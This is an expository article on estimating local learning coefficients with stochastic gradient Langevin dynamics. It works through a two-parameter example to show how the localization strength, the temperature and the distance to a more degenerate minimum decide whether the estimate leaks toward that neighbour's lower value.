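# Whether Langevin sampling can tell apart nearby network parameters with different local learning coefficients

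## Local learning coefficients and how Langevin sampling estimates them

The local learning coefficient measures how degenerate a minimum of a loss function is. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. The weights of a trained network can usually change along some directions or curved paths while the loss stays the same or rises very slowly. The more room there is for such changes, the lower the coefficient.

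Exact values are known for only a few families of models, so researchers have to estimate the coefficient for most networks. The usual method comes from *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Murfet and Wei, 2023), and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account. The method runs stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent, from the weights of interest and records how far the loss rises on average. Researchers have tracked these estimates during training in language models of up to 100 million parameters, and *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) reports that changes in the estimate coincide with changes in what a model does.

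Uses like that depend on comparing one set of weights with another. But two minima with different true coefficients can lie close together, and a sampler that starts at one can move to the other. It is then unclear which minimum the estimate describes.

### Volume near a minimum

Let L(w) be the population loss, meaning the average loss of a model with parameters w = (w₁, …, w_d) over the whole data distribution. Let w* be a local minimum and write K(w) = L(w) − L(w*) for the excess loss. Take a small ball around w* in which no point has lower loss than w*, and let V(t) be the volume of the part of the ball where K(w) < t. As the tolerance t goes to zero, V(t) shrinks, and the coefficient is about the speed at which it does so:

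V(t) ≈ c t^λ (−log t)^(m−1)

*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) gives this law for any analytic loss, including any polynomial. The exponent λ is a positive rational number and the multiplicity m is a whole number between 1 and d. The local learning coefficient λ(w*) is the exponent for a ball small enough that shrinking it further doesn't change the exponent.

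For example, when m = 1, cutting the tolerance by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the low-loss volume by a factor of 100 if λ = 1/2, but by a factor of only 10 if λ = 1/4. The constant c does not affect either factor.

At an ordinary minimum, where the loss curves upward in all d directions, K is close to a sum of squares. The region K < t is then an ellipsoid whose axes have lengths proportional to √t, so its volume is proportional to t^(d/2). In this regular case, λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the amount of curvature affects only c. If the loss curves in d′ of the directions and is exactly flat in the others, the same calculation gives λ = d′/2. For this reason, an introductory post, *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, treats 2λ as an effective number of dimensions ("RLCT", short for real log canonical threshold, is the name for λ in algebraic geometry).

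Counting flat directions is not enough in general, though. The one-parameter loss K = w⁴ has no flat direction, yet K < t means |w| < t^(1/4), so λ = 1/4, which would correspond to half a dimension. Lau and colleagues give an example, K = (w₁ − 1)² (w₁² + w₂²)⁴, in which an isolated minimum is more degenerate than a line of minima. Points on the line w₁ = 1 have a flat direction and λ = 1/2. The isolated minimum, at the origin, has no flat direction, but near it K grows only as the eighth power of the distance. The region K < t there is roughly a disc of radius t^(1/8) and area proportional to t^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

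The multiplicity m is a finer correction. For K = w₁² w₂² on the square where both coordinates run from −1 to 1, the region where K < t has area 2 t^(1/2) (−log t) + 4 t^(1/2). A thin strip along either axis alone would have area proportional to t^(1/2). The crossing of the two strips adds the logarithm, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. If two points have equal λ, the one with the larger m has slightly more low-loss volume.

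For a general loss, a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that there are new coordinates u in which K is locally a product of even powers u_j^(2k_j) and the volume factor of the coordinate change is a product of powers u_j^(h_j) times a positive function. Then λ is the smallest of the numbers (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the number of coordinates that attain this minimum. Finding these coordinates is impractical for most models, so people estimate λ by sampling instead. If K is already a product of even powers, no coordinate change is needed, so every h_j is zero and λ is the smallest 1/(2k_j).

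A local learning coefficient is defined at a single point. The zero set is the set of parameters that attain the minimum population loss, and the global learning coefficient is the smallest local learning coefficient over that set. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) notes that points of the zero set can have different local values, so the value at any single point gives only an upper bound on the global one.

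### A loss with two values on one zero set

The simplest place to watch nearby points disagree is the two-parameter loss

K(w₁, w₂) = w₁² w₂⁴.

Up to a constant factor, K is the excess loss of a regression model that predicts y as w₁ w₂² x when y is pure noise. Lau and colleagues include it among their test cases. K is zero exactly on the two coordinate axes, where w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0.

In a ball of radius less than |b| around a point (0, b) with b ≠ 0, w₂ stays away from zero, so K behaves like b⁴ w₁². The region K < t is a strip along the vertical axis of half-width about t^(1/2)/b². Its area scales as t^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.

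Near a point (a, 0) on the horizontal axis with a ≠ 0, K behaves like a² w₂⁴. The low-loss strip has half-width about t^(1/4)/√|a|, so its area scales as t^(1/4) and λ = 1/4.

At the origin neither approximation holds, but the area can still be worked out. On the square with both coordinates between −1 and 1, the area where K < t is exactly

8 t^(1/4) − 4 t^(1/2).

For small t the t^(1/4) term dominates, so λ = 1/4 with m = 1. Algebra gives the same values. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) show that the local learning coefficient is 1/k at a smooth point of the zero set where K vanishes to order k. It is therefore 1/2 on the vertical axis, where the order is two, and 1/4 on the horizontal axis, where the order is four. Their method for crossings gives 1/4 at the origin.

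So along the vertical axis the coefficient is 1/2 everywhere except at the origin, where it drops to 1/4. A point cannot be less degenerate than all the zero-set points around it, because the local value at a point P equals the minimum of the local values over all zero-set points in a small enough ball around P. For any zero-set point Q inside that ball, a smaller ball around Q also fits inside it. The low-loss volume near P is therefore at least as large as the low-loss volume near Q and cannot shrink faster, so λ(P) is no larger than λ(Q). λ(P) is also no smaller than the minimum, because finitely many small balls cover the zero set near P, and a sum of finitely many powers of t behaves, as t goes to zero, like the power with the smallest exponent. The coefficient at the origin cannot be 1/2, since every ball around the origin contains points (a, 0), where the coefficient is below 1/2.

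The neighbourhood must be small enough to exclude more degenerate points. The point (0, 0.001) has λ = 1/2, because a ball of radius 0.0005 around it misses the horizontal axis. The coefficient stays at 1/2 for every nonzero b, however small. A neighbourhood whose size is fixed in advance can give a different exponent. For example, a square window centred at (0, 0.5) that extends 0.4 in each direction stops short of the horizontal axis, and for small t the low-loss area inside it is about 17.8 t^(1/2). If the window extends 0.6, it includes part of the horizontal axis, and the area is about 6.2 t^(1/4) to leading order. The true coefficient at the centre is 1/2 in both cases, but the low-loss area scales with the lower exponent whenever the window reaches a more degenerate point.

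The definition avoids this by shrinking the ball before shrinking t, but a sampler cannot do the same because it explores a region of nonzero width.

The true coefficient does not depend on the choice of coordinates, so it does not depend on how distance is measured. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) recalls that an analytic change of coordinates leaves local values at interior points unchanged, and Lau and colleagues give a short proof of a similar result. A smooth, invertible change multiplies small volumes by factors that stay between two positive constants, and c absorbs these factors. Measuring w₂ in units a hundred times smaller, for example, would move the point (0, 0.1) to (0, 10) but leave its λ at 1/2. The same rescaling would greatly affect a sampler that explores about one unit in each direction.

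### From a volume exponent to an average loss

Nobody can measure V(t) directly in a space of a million dimensions. The estimator gets at the exponent through an average. Suppose one could draw parameters from the ball with probability density proportional to exp(−nβ K(w)), where n is the number of data points and β is a positive number, the inverse temperature. If V(t) is proportional to t^λ, then the excess loss of a random draw has a density proportional to

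t^(λ−1) exp(−nβ t),

because t^(λ−1) is, up to a constant, the rate at which volume accumulates at loss level t. For large nβ the ball's edge hardly matters, and this is a gamma distribution, whose mean is λ/(nβ). Multiply the average excess loss by nβ and λ comes out. In the regular case each of the d curved directions contributes 1/2, for a total of d/2, as it should.

In practice there is only the empirical loss L_n, the average over the n data points, and the estimator is

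λ̂(w*) = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)),

where E is the average over the sampled parameters. The gamma calculation also shows at which scale the estimator works. Typical samples have an excess loss of around λ/(nβ), so the estimate reflects how volume grows at tolerances of that size. The definition concerns the limit t → 0, and the two agree only if nβ is large enough for the leading power of t to have taken over.

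The theory behind the choice of β comes from model selection. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, which appeared in a journal in 2013, was after the free energy F, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the data once one averages over its prior. For large n,

F = n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term of constant order,

where w₀ is an optimal parameter and λ is the global coefficient. In the regular case λ log n becomes (d/2) log n, the penalty in the familiar Bayesian information criterion. Computing F directly means integrating over the whole parameter space. Watanabe found a way round: there is exactly one inverse temperature between 0 and 1 at which the average of n L_n(w), over the posterior at that temperature, equals F. That inverse temperature depends on the unknown data distribution, but as n grows it approaches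 1/log n. The average at β = 1/log n is the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, or WBIC, and its two leading terms are n L_n(w₀) + λ log n. Subtract n L_n(w₀), divide by log n, and what is left is the estimator above, in its global form.

The estimator uses β = 1/log n instead of β = 1, the ordinary posterior, because L_n differs from L by sampling noise that is as large as the signal near the zero set. In Watanabe's proof, this noise enters the exponent with a factor √β, so it fades if β goes to zero. But nβ must still grow, or the samples would never settle near the minimum. Setting β = 1/log n meets both conditions. For n = 1,000, β ≈ 0.145 and nβ ≈ 145; for n = 1,000,000, β ≈ 0.072 and nβ ≈ 72,000. Convergence is still slow because there is generally a random error that shrinks only like 1/√(log n).

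Watanabe's main theorem covers β = β₀/log n for any fixed β₀ > 0, not only β₀ = 1. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) cites it to justify other temperatures, which experimenters often prefer because the sampler behaves better.

The remaining step is to make the average local. Lau and colleagues replace the prior over the whole parameter space with a Gaussian centred at w*, which gives the localized posterior

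p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L_n(w) − γ‖w − w*‖²/2).

The localization strength γ is the precision of the Gaussian, so its standard deviation is 1/√γ in each coordinate. The Gaussian replaces the ball in the definition, but it is unbounded, and the theorems assume a bounded region. Hitchcock and Hoogland, who use the same prior, acknowledge this departure from the theory.

### The sampler

Langevin sampling rests on a fact about random motion. If a particle drifts up the gradient of log p, at half that gradient, while standard Brownian noise shakes it, then under fairly mild conditions p is the distribution that the motion leaves unchanged. A computer can only take discrete steps. SGLD takes them, and it estimates the gradient of the loss from a random minibatch of the data to save time. Starting from w*, each step adds to the current parameters w_t the change

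Δw_t = −(ε/2) [ nβ g_t + γ (w_t − w*) ] + √ε η_t.

Here g_t is the gradient of the average minibatch loss at w_t. The term nβ g_t pushes the parameters downhill in proportion to nβ. The term γ (w_t − w*) pulls them back toward the starting point w* in proportion to their distance from it. The vector η_t contains an independent standard normal value for each parameter, so √ε η_t adds noise of variance ε to each coordinate. The factor ε/2 in front of the bracket keeps drift and noise in the proportion that the target distribution requires, but this proportion is exactly right only in the limit of small steps with full gradients.

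After T steps, the average loss along the chain takes the place of the expectation:

λ̂(w*) = nβ [ (1/T) Σ L_n(w_t) − L_n(w*) ].

For large networks, Lau and colleagues record the minibatch loss at each step instead of L_n(w_t), which avoids computing the loss on the full dataset every time.

Four settings are therefore open to the experimenter:

- The localization strength γ sets how far from w* the samples can spread where the loss does not hold them back.
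- The inverse temperature β, through the product nβ, sets how sharply the sampler feels a rise in loss.
- The step size ε sets how far the chain moves per step, at the price of accuracy when it is large.
- The chain length T sets how much time the chain has to spread out from its starting point.

None of the four appears in the definition of λ(w*).

In the running example, with K in place of the empirical loss and a start at (0, b), the gradient of K is (2 w₁ w₂⁴, 4 w₁² w₂³), which vanishes on the whole vertical axis. If noise moves w₁ away from zero, the loss pushes it back with a force proportional to b⁴ near the start. If noise moves w₂, the loss does not resist, and only the spring pulls it back. Whenever w₁ is not exactly zero, the second component of the gradient even pushes w₂ slightly in the wrong direction, toward zero and so toward the origin. The low-loss strip widens as w₂ approaches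 zero, and at the origin it joins the horizontal axis, where the coefficient is 1/4.

The true local learning coefficient at the starting point (0, b) is 1/2, however close b is to zero. But the chain has finite width, temperature and length, and the proofs that the estimator converges to λ(w*) assume that the sampled region contains no point more degenerate than w*. The question is therefore whether the estimator returns 1/2 or 1/4 from this starting point.

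## Three views of what an estimate at one point measures

Whether 1/4 would be a wrong answer at (0, b) depends on what the estimate is meant to measure. It could approximate the local learning coefficient λ(w*) at the starting point, or at least rank points correctly. It could approximate the lowest coefficient in the region around w*. Or it could be a measurement at one width and one temperature, which need not match any coefficient. The papers by Lau and colleagues contain support for all three views.

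### The local value, or at least the order

Lau and colleagues built the estimator to approximate λ(w*), but in the 2023 paper they aim mainly to get the "ordinality" right, meaning that a more degenerate point should receive a lower estimate. This is easier because many errors preserve the order. If poor sampling lowers every estimate by a fifth, the ranking stays the same. The correct order is also enough for many purposes. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that applications often depend more on relative changes, such as a rise during training, than on absolute values.

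Leakage is a more harmful kind of error because it affects only points that have a more degenerate neighbour. If it lowers the estimate at (0, b) from 1/2 to 0.3, the origin, with a coefficient of 1/4, still correctly ranks below (0, b). But a minimum of some other loss, with λ = 1/3 and without a more degenerate point nearby, would rank above (0, b) if estimated accurately, even though its true coefficient is lower. Complete leakage would also erase the difference between the estimates at (0, b) and the origin.

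In their later paper, Lau and colleagues identify a gap in the stronger claim, that the estimate approaches λ(w*) itself. The free energy of a small ball around w* contains the term λ(w*) log n. Replacing the ball with a Gaussian gives λ̃(w*) log n instead, where λ̃(w*) is the coefficient for the Gaussian-weighted integral. Watanabe's proofs extend to this case and show that the average loss recovers λ̃(w*), but not that λ̃(w*) equals λ(w*). Lau and colleagues conjecture that the two are equal under certain conditions on γ. They leave the proof and the exact conditions to future work, and say that all their empirical findings so far fit the conjecture.

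Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) give the local view some support in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They extend singular learning theory to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, and use the same kind of estimator. They note that for any fixed nβ, number of samples and neighbourhood of w*, a narrow enough Gaussian keeps all the samples inside that neighbourhood with probability as close to 1 as one likes. So at any fixed nβ, an experimenter who knew where the more degenerate neighbour was could keep the samples away from it.

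### The lowest value in the neighbourhood

The existing proofs cover less than the local view needs. In the 2023 paper, Lau and colleagues derive the free energy of a ball around w* from three hypotheses:

1. No point in the ball has a lower population loss than w*.
2. No point in the ball with the same loss as w* has a lower local learning coefficient.
3. The model has relatively finite variance in the ball. All minimizers there must give the same predictions. Also, if r is the difference in log-likelihood between a minimizer and another parameter w, the average of r² must be at most a constant times the average of r, which is the excess loss.

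Hitchcock and Hoogland include the first two conditions in their definition of the estimator. The definition requires a connected open neighbourhood whose closure is compact, which in practice means a bounded one. Throughout that closure, w* must have the lowest loss and be at least as degenerate as every other minimizer. Watanabe's convergence theorem applies under these conditions and some technical ones.

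At (0, b), the first hypothesis holds for a ball of any size because K is never negative. The third also holds, since Lau and colleagues observe that it always does when the model can reproduce the true data distribution exactly, as every point on the two axes does in this example. Only the second hypothesis depends on the radius. It holds if the radius is less than |b| and fails if the ball reaches past the horizontal axis. A less degenerate point therefore meets the hypotheses if the neighbourhood excludes the more degenerate point nearby.

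If the neighbourhood is too large, the estimator still converges, but to a different number. Elliott and colleagues prove that an average over a suitable region U around w* tends to λ(U), the lowest local coefficient among the minimizers in U. They recover λ(w*) by shrinking U to w*. *Almost Bayesian* (2025), a paper on the dynamics of stochastic gradient descent, also treats the radius as a choice and notes that enlarging it cannot raise the coefficient.

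The usual estimator has no such radius, because a Gaussian's density is positive everywhere, whatever the value of γ. Four standard deviations from w*, the density along a line is still about 1/3,000 of its peak value. Elliott and colleagues conclude that the limit for large nβ does not depend on the Gaussian's width. The region U is then the whole parameter space, so at (0, b) the limit is 1/4 for every fixed γ.

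In the running example, the exponents on the two axes are 1/4 and 1/2, so each 10,000-fold rise in nβ makes the low-loss area near the horizontal axis 10 times larger relative to the area near the vertical axis. A fixed penalty of a factor of 3,000 can therefore delay the switch until nβ is very large, but it can't prevent it.

This also narrows the conjecture about λ̃(w*). If γ is fixed and w* is a global minimum, equality can hold only if no point in the zero set is more degenerate than w*. Otherwise, γ would have to grow with n for equality to hold.

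The neighbourhood view is an interpretation of assumptions stated by the people who developed the estimator, and nobody seems to defend it against them. Lau and colleagues wrote down both the second hypothesis and the conjecture that, if true, would let users worry less about it.

### A quantity at a finite scale

The first two views concern limits, but every actual estimate comes from one choice of γ, β, step size and chain length. Lau and colleagues note that their estimate depends on γ, although their notation omits it. They also compare it with PAC-Bayes flatness measures, which give the average rise in loss when random noise perturbs the weights. Their estimator differs from these measures in the factor nβ and the noise distribution. On the finite-scale view, this average rise is the quantity of interest, whether or not it is close to its limit.

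A short calculation shows how far from the limit it can be. Take one direction in which the excess loss is h w²/2, where h > 0 is the curvature. The direction contributes 1/2 to the true coefficient, whatever the value of h. The localized posterior in this direction is a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh + γ), so the contribution to the estimate is

(1/2) · nβh / (nβh + γ).

A direction's contribution is close to 1/2 if its curvature h is much larger than γ/(nβ), and close to zero if h is much smaller. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet give nβ = 10 and γ = 300 as settings for recent experiments on the language model Pythia-6.9B, so the threshold γ/(nβ) is 30. A direction with curvature 300 then contributes about 0.45, and one with curvature 3 contributes about 0.05. The estimate is roughly half the number of directions with curvature above the threshold.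 If a researcher measures two sets of weights with the same settings, the threshold is the same for both, so the estimates can be meaningfully compared even if neither is near λ.

Chen and Murfet go further and treat temperature as part of what the estimate measures. They decompose the distribution of text into patterns of different strengths, which they call modes. In a simple case, a mode is a pair of tokens and its strength is the square root of the pair's probability, so a pair that occurs once in a million has strength 0.001. Dropping all modes weaker than some cutoff leaves a simplified distribution with its own loss function.

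They then ask whether the estimator could tell the two losses apart. Imagine two SGLD chains with the same starting point and the same injected noise, one following the full loss and the other following the simplified loss. Suppose that, everywhere the chains go, the gradients of the two losses differ by less than A and the losses themselves by less than B. If the pull toward w* is strong enough, it keeps the chains from drifting apart. For a constant step size, and leaving aside terms that become small with enough data and large minibatches, the two estimates differ by less than

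nβ Q A / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2 nβ B.

Here Q bounds how fast the loss changes with the weights, and M bounds how fast its gradient changes. The overall bound grows with nβ. To keep that bound the same at a lower temperature (higher β), A and B must be smaller, so the simplified loss must keep weaker modes. Chen and Murfet conclude that β acts as a "resolution dial", and that a colder sampler registers rarer token pairs.

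The theorem supports only part of this. It gives an upper limit on the effect of weak modes but doesn't show that the estimate responds to stronger ones. It also requires nβM < γ, which means M < 30 at the Pythia settings. Chen and Murfet found no curvature measurements for large transformers, and the closest figure they cite, for a small image network, is about 150. The same condition puts every curvature h below the threshold γ/(nβ), so each direction in the quadratic calculation contributes less than 1/4 instead of 1/2. The proof therefore applies only where the pull toward w* outweighs the loss, and estimates there are far from their limit. This fits a finite-scale view well but gives little reason to interpret the estimate as λ(w*).

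Another argument for this view is that trained language models probably aren't at a minimum of the population loss. If they aren't, the definition of λ(w*) doesn't apply to them, but one can still measure the average rise in loss. Chen and Murfet suggest that the weights may be a local minimum of the simplified loss, which contains the patterns the model has learned, though they say this doesn't fully settle the matter.

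The drawback is that the settings become part of the result. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) acknowledges this by calling its measurement a "finite-scale diagnostic". It asks researchers to declare the localization width and check whether their reported trend persists across a range of widths. It also fixes a main width by convention and reports the others alongside it, to prevent anyone from choosing a favourable one after seeing the results.

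Two estimates made with the same settings can differ even when the true coefficients are equal, as the quadratic example shows. Only the limit λ(w*) is independent of the choice of units, so two networks that compute the same function with differently scaled weights can get different estimates.

### Where the views part

Under the local view, γ must be large enough to keep the sampler away from the more degenerate neighbour. Such a γ exists at a fixed nβ, but a larger γ also raises the threshold γ/(nβ), so curved directions contribute less than their full amount to the estimate. A researcher could remove the leakage and still get an estimate well below 1/2. Whether some γ avoids both problems depends on the distance to the neighbour and the shape of the loss in between, and a researcher usually knows neither.

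More data or colder sampling increases nβ, which has a different effect under each view. If the sampler stays in a bounded region that excludes the neighbour, a larger nβ brings the estimate at (0, b) closer to 1/2. With a Gaussian of fixed width, a larger nβ eventually brings the estimate down to 1/4. On the finite-scale view, changing nβ changes the quantity being measured, so there is no correct temperature to approach.

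All of these limits assume samples from the localized posterior. A real chain starts at w* and takes a finite number of steps, so it may stop before it reaches the neighbour. The estimate could then be near 1/2 because the chain has not reached equilibrium, even at settings where the exact average would be close to 1/4. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard what determines the "effective support" of such chains as a central open issue.

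It is also unclear how well the existing tests apply to nearby points. The 2023 paper by Lau and colleagues includes an ordering test on two minima of one small loss, but the minima lie about one unit apart. For deep linear networks, Hitchcock and Hoogland note that the earlier tests compared estimates only with the minimum coefficient over the zero set. An estimator that always leaked completely to the most degenerate point would pass such a test. A test for leakage has to start at a less degenerate point whose coefficient is known and vary the distance to a more degenerate one.

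## Localization strength and temperature: when the lower value leaks in

If every draw came exactly from the localized posterior, the estimate at (0, b) would depend only on the localization strength γ, the product nβ, and the distance b to the more degenerate axis. For the running example, one can work out this dependence almost entirely by hand. The figures given below for this example come from that calculation and from numerical integration of the resulting formula, not from a published source. The calculation uses the population excess loss K instead of the empirical loss, so it does not account for noise in the data.

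### The exact average on the example

Write N for nβ. Around the starting point (0, b), the localized posterior is proportional to

exp(−N w₁² w₂⁴ − γ w₁²/2 − γ (w₂ − b)²/2).

For a fixed w₂ this is a Gaussian in w₁ with mean zero and variance 1/(2N w₂⁴ + γ). At that height, N times the average excess loss is therefore

N w₂⁴ / (2N w₂⁴ + γ).

The estimate is the mean of this fraction over w₂. Integrating out w₁ leaves w₂ with a density proportional to

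(2N w₂⁴ + γ)^(−1/2) exp(−γ (w₂ − b)²/2).

The fraction is close to 1/2 where 2N w₂⁴ is much larger than γ, and it falls to zero at w₂ = 0. The first factor of the density is the width of the low-loss strip at height w₂, and the strip is widest where it meets the horizontal axis. The second factor penalizes distance from the start.

With b = 1, n = 1,000,000 and β = 1/log n, N is about 72,400. At γ = 1, the strip is about 380 times wider at w₂ = 0 than at the start, and the penalty cuts the density there by only 40%. Nearly all the samples gather in a narrow band around the horizontal axis, where the fraction averages 1/4. At γ = 10, the strip is 120 times wider and the penalty cuts the density by a factor of about 150, so both regions contribute samples. At γ = 100, the penalty cuts the density by a factor of about 10²², and no sample reaches the horizontal axis.

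The table gives the resulting estimates at (0, 1), where the true coefficient is 1/2, and at (1, 0), where it is 1/4. The last two columns show the same calculation for N = 30.

| γ | (0, 1), N ≈ 72,400 | (1, 0), N ≈ 72,400 | (0, 1), N = 30 | (1, 0), N = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.47 | 0.002 | 0.003 | below 0.001 |

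At γ = 1 and the standard temperature, the two points have almost the same estimate, although one true value is twice the other. At (0, 1), the estimate rises fairly abruptly with γ, from 0.31 at γ = 5 to 0.498 at γ = 20.

### What a large γ costs

Raising γ too far lowers the estimate at (0, 1) again, back to 0.25 near γ = 145,000 (about 2N). The Gaussian now constrains w₁ as tightly as the loss does, so the samples spread less far up the sides of the valley and the average excess loss falls by half. This drop does not involve the horizontal axis. An estimate of 0.25 is therefore not enough to tell whether γ is far too small or far too large.

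The estimate at the more degenerate point, (1, 0), falls at a much smaller γ. The loss there is roughly N w₂⁴ in the w₂ direction, which alone would let w₂ vary over a width of about N^(−1/4). The Gaussian begins to narrow that spread once γ is comparable to √N, about 270. At γ = 270, the estimate at (1, 0) is 0.18, while the one at (0, 1) is still 0.50. In general, a direction in which the loss grows like w^(2k) stops contributing fully once γ nears N^(1/k), so flatter directions are affected first. For γ far above these thresholds, the estimates at (0, 1) and (1, 0) approach N/γ and 3N/γ². They stay in the right order in this example, but their ratio, which should be 2, grows without limit as γ increases.

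Here, any γ between about 11 and 80 puts both estimates within 10% of the true values. For (0, 1) alone, the upper limit is about 16,000.

The window closes as the points move closer together. Rescaling the coordinates shows that the estimate at (0, b) with settings N and γ equals the estimate at (0, 1) with settings N b⁶ and γ b². Halving the distance is therefore equivalent to dividing N by 64 and γ by 4. At (0, 0.5), γ = 100 still gives 0.485. At (0, 0.25), N b⁶ is only about 18, and no choice of γ brings the estimate above about 0.30. The valley there is so shallow that a Gaussian strong enough to keep the samples from reaching the horizontal axis also suppresses the signal. Restoring the window that exists at b = 1 would require an N 4,096 times larger.

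For a loss that is quadratic near w*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, write down the whole downward bias. If μ₁, …, μ_d are the curvatures in the d principal directions, the estimate is

(1/2) Σ N μ_i / (N μ_i + γ).

This is the one-direction formula from the previous section, summed over all directions. It is also half of what David MacKay called the effective number of well-determined parameters. If γ is large compared with every Nμ_i, the estimate reduces to N/(2γ) times the sum of the curvatures, so it depends only on the average curvature around w* and no longer counts curved directions.

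Ji and colleagues found little or no usable range of γ in a real network. In Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, samples under standard localization moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. They write that a localization strong enough to prevent this "leaves only the prior". These samples left the region where the model still works, which is a different failure from leakage along the zero set. The difficulty is the same in both cases, because a γ large enough to confine the samples is too large for the loss to still shape them.

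A third possible cause of a low estimate is multiplicity, and no choice of γ removes it. If the multiplicity m at w* exceeds 1, the low-loss volume contains a power of a logarithm, and the estimate's error relative to λ shrinks only as (m − 1)/log N. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* tests K = u²v² at the origin, with N = 10,000 and a Gaussian of standard deviation 2. The coefficient there is 1/2, but the exact average is about 0.43. None of this shortfall is leakage, because no point in the zero set of this loss is more degenerate than the origin.

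### Two regions and a logarithm

The exact calculation depends on the special form of w₁² w₂⁴, but the competition behind it is general. Let w* have coefficient λ₁, and let the nearest more degenerate part of the zero set lie at distance b and have coefficient λ₂ < λ₁. The quantity to study is the total weight of the localized posterior before normalization,

Z(N) = ∫ exp(−N K(w) − γ‖w − w*‖²/2) dw.

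Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, proves that for large N, the integral of exp(−N K) times a fixed function that vanishes outside a bounded region shrinks like a constant times N^(−λ) (log N)^(m−1). Here λ and m are the coefficient and multiplicity of the most degenerate zero-set points that the function touches. The constant is an average of the function over only those points. Larsson notes that a Gaussian factor reweights this average.

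One can therefore cut the Gaussian into a piece around w* that stays clear of the neighbour and a piece that contains the neighbour. Taking m = 1 in both places, and pulling out the penalty for the distance b, gives

Z(N) ≈ C₁ N^(−λ₁) + C₂ exp(−γb²/2) N^(−λ₂).

The estimate follows from Z by differentiation. Each derivative with respect to N brings down a factor −K, so N times the average of K equals −d log Z / d log N. Applied to the two terms, this yields

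λ̂ ≈ (1 − p) λ₁ + p λ₂,

where p is the second term's share of Z. With exact samples the estimate is thus a weighted average of the two local values, and p measures the leakage. The odds are

p/(1 − p) = (C₂/C₁) N^(λ₁−λ₂) exp(−γb²/2).

If the constants are left aside, the local value survives only if

γb²/2 > (λ₁ − λ₂) log N.

The left side is the penalty for moving to the neighbour, and the right side is the neighbour's advantage in volume, both in natural-log units.

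In the running example, the gap is 1/4 and log N is 11.2, so the rule predicts the switch at γ = 5.6/b². At b = 1, the exact calculation reaches the halfway value, 0.375, at γ ≈ 7 rather than 5.6. The constants account for the difference. They matter most when the gap is small, because (λ₁ − λ₂) log N is then only a few units, similar in size to log(C₂/C₁).

Gaps in a neural network can be much larger than 1/4, since coefficients there run into the hundreds or more. The required γ grows in proportion to the gap, and for a gap of 10 at the same N it is about 224/b². The Gaussian's standard deviation in each coordinate is then about b/15, so the neighbour has to be fifteen standard deviations away, far more than the two or three that might seem enough to keep the samples local.

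Large gaps also make the switch sharper. With a gap of 10, p falls from 99% to 1% as γb² rises from roughly 215 to 233. With a single neighbour, the estimate would rise by nearly 10 within a narrow range of γ, but in the running example the change stretches from γ = 1 to γ = 20.

This also turns the earlier squeeze into a general condition. If h is the smallest curvature at w* that the estimate should count, γ has to stay well below Nh. A usable γ exists only if

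N h b² is much larger than 2 (λ₁ − λ₂) log N.

With a gap of 10 and N ≈ 72,400, keeping out a neighbour at distance 1 means losing directions with curvature below about 0.003, which may be harmless. The threshold rises to 0.3 at distance 0.1 and to 31 at distance 0.01. Halving the distance quadruples the threshold even if the valley around w* keeps its shape.

Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 in their deep linear network experiments, and they recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 when sampling runs go wrong. Under the rule, at N ≈ 72,400, γ = 1 keeps out a neighbour whose learning coefficient is lower by 10 only if that neighbour is more than about 15 away, and γ = 10 only if it is more than 4.7 away. These are Euclidean distances over all the weights, so in a network with a million weights, moving each one by 0.005 covers a distance of 5.

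The formula is least reliable for large networks, where the constants C₁ and C₂ come from volumes in very many dimensions. Their ratio can be exponentially large or small in the number of parameters, so log(C₂/C₁) may not be small compared with (λ₁ − λ₂) log N. C₂ also adds up the contributions of separate neighbours at similar distances, so a thousand equal ones would raise the required γb²/2 by log 1,000, about 7. For a large network, the formula therefore gives how γ must scale with b and N more reliably than it gives the value of γ.

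### More data at a fixed γ, and a γ that grows

At a fixed γ the lower value eventually dominates the estimate, as the previous section showed. How soon this happens depends heavily on the gap, so a γ that is stronger than necessary for one pair of points can be too weak for another. In the running example with γ = 10 and b = 1, the estimate reaches the halfway value of 0.375 at N ≈ 31 million, which takes about 600 million data points at β = 1/log n. With γ = 100, it reaches that value only at N ≈ 10⁸⁴, so the limit has no practical meaning. But if the gap is 10, γ = 100 fails once 10 log N exceeds 50, at N ≈ 150.

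A hard ball of radius below b, by contrast, gives the neighbour no weight, and more data can only improve the estimate. With samples confined to a ball of radius 0.5 around (0, 1), the estimate is 0.50 at N ≈ 72,400 and stays there as N grows. Nothing inside the ball pulls samples toward the centre, so the estimate also avoids the bias from a large γ.

To use a ball, the experimenter has to know roughly where the neighbour is. Confining a sampler to a ball also makes an already hard sampling problem no easier, which is why Lau and colleagues introduced the Gaussian. Ji and colleagues combine a Gaussian with an explicit region, which they choose so that the model's predictions stay the same inside it. That isn't enough to prevent leakage, because every point on both axes of the running example gives identical predictions. The region also has to be small in distance.

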